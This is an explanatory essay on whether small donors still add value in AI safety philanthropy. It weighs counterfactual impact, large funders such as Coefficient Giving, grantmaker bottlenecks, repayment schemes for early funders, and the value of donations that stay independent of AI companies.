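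How much this helps depends on what the later money would have done otherwise. Suppose $25,000 pays for a pilot with a 5% chance of becoming an organisation that spends $2 million of the new money. On average, the gift leads to $100,000 of later spending. But if that money would otherwise have gone to something 80% as good, the improvement is worth only $20,000, less than the gift itself. If the next-best use were only half as good, it would be worth $50,000. (The pilot may also produce something useful on its own.)

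Early gifts are therefore most valuable if good organisations are scarce. EA Funds thinks they are, and Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found organisations is one of the things limiting funding. Resolution also admits that it may worsen the shortage by hiring these researchers itself, and it doesn't plan to train beginners. This strengthens the case for programmes like AI Safety Camp, if the beginners they train eventually become good enough to lead.

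### Will large funders fill every gap?

Large funders already provide some of the money that small donors might otherwise give. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety and related work. It also approved more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI. Resolution's $160 million was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation, so small funders can't count on being much faster. If a large funder is going to meet a project's full budget, an earlier gift from a small donor may only save the large funder money.

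Something similar has happened in global health. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) points out that the gift was about as large as all the grants GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, expected to make that year. GiveWell also lowered its standard for new grants from eight times its benchmark to six. A grant that just meets the new standard does about 25% less good per dollar than one that just met the old standard, so a small donor's extra $100 probably achieves less too.

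To keep small funders involved, a commenter on Manifund's post about Timaeus proposed repaying them when a larger funder later supports the same project. If a small funder gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave it $500,000, $50,000 of the larger grant would go back to the small funder. The small funder could then spend the money again, and would have a reason to back projects that Coefficient Giving was likely to support instead of avoiding them. This would help mainly if small funders were faster or better at spotting good projects.

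But large funders leave some gaps even when they have the money. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without enough grantmakers, money usually sits unspent for another year. One commenter, who has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. The commenter could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and the fund's temporary evaluators already direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work.

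Coefficient Giving replied that some good organisations want money from other sources, and that some could use more but not well enough to meet its standard. Others had only recently found a use for more money or were waiting for staff to assess them. It also spends much of its time finding people to start new projects, which takes longer than assessing applications. So funders may be able to give out more money quickly, as the commenter argued, even though Coefficient Giving's staff can't do everything they want to.

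### What small donors can still add

If good judgement is the main shortage, a small donor's knowledge may help more than their money. Someone who has worked with a talented but unknown researcher could give $200, or write a detailed public comment that persuades a regrantor to give $20,000. EA Funds argues that individuals without good contacts tend to fund the projects that are easiest to find, which often need help least. It wants those donors to give to its fund instead, but concedes that some well-connected people can do better by themselves.

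In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a Manifund regrantor describes looking for projects that are too small or politically awkward for other funders, and for people who are little known or don't realise they could ask for money. More large donations may do little for a student who needs $900 to present a paper. More small-grant programmes might help, and Resolution's grant includes a modest budget for funding outside researchers.

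Many newer arrangements for choosing AI safety grants, such as Lightcone Commons, are for wealthier people. Coefficient Giving invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year.

Small donors may matter most to organisations that need to stay independent of AI companies and their staff. According to Transformer, Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has noted that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of charities that might do these reviews. These donors may also be reluctant to fund campaigns for a pause in AI development. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

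Some groups can't take money from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder. That was part of the reason Adam Gleave gave $100,000 through Manifund to SaferAI, a French group that rates companies' risk management. A hundred people giving $200 each would raise only a fifth of that amount, but it could pay for a four-month study of a company that none of them works for.
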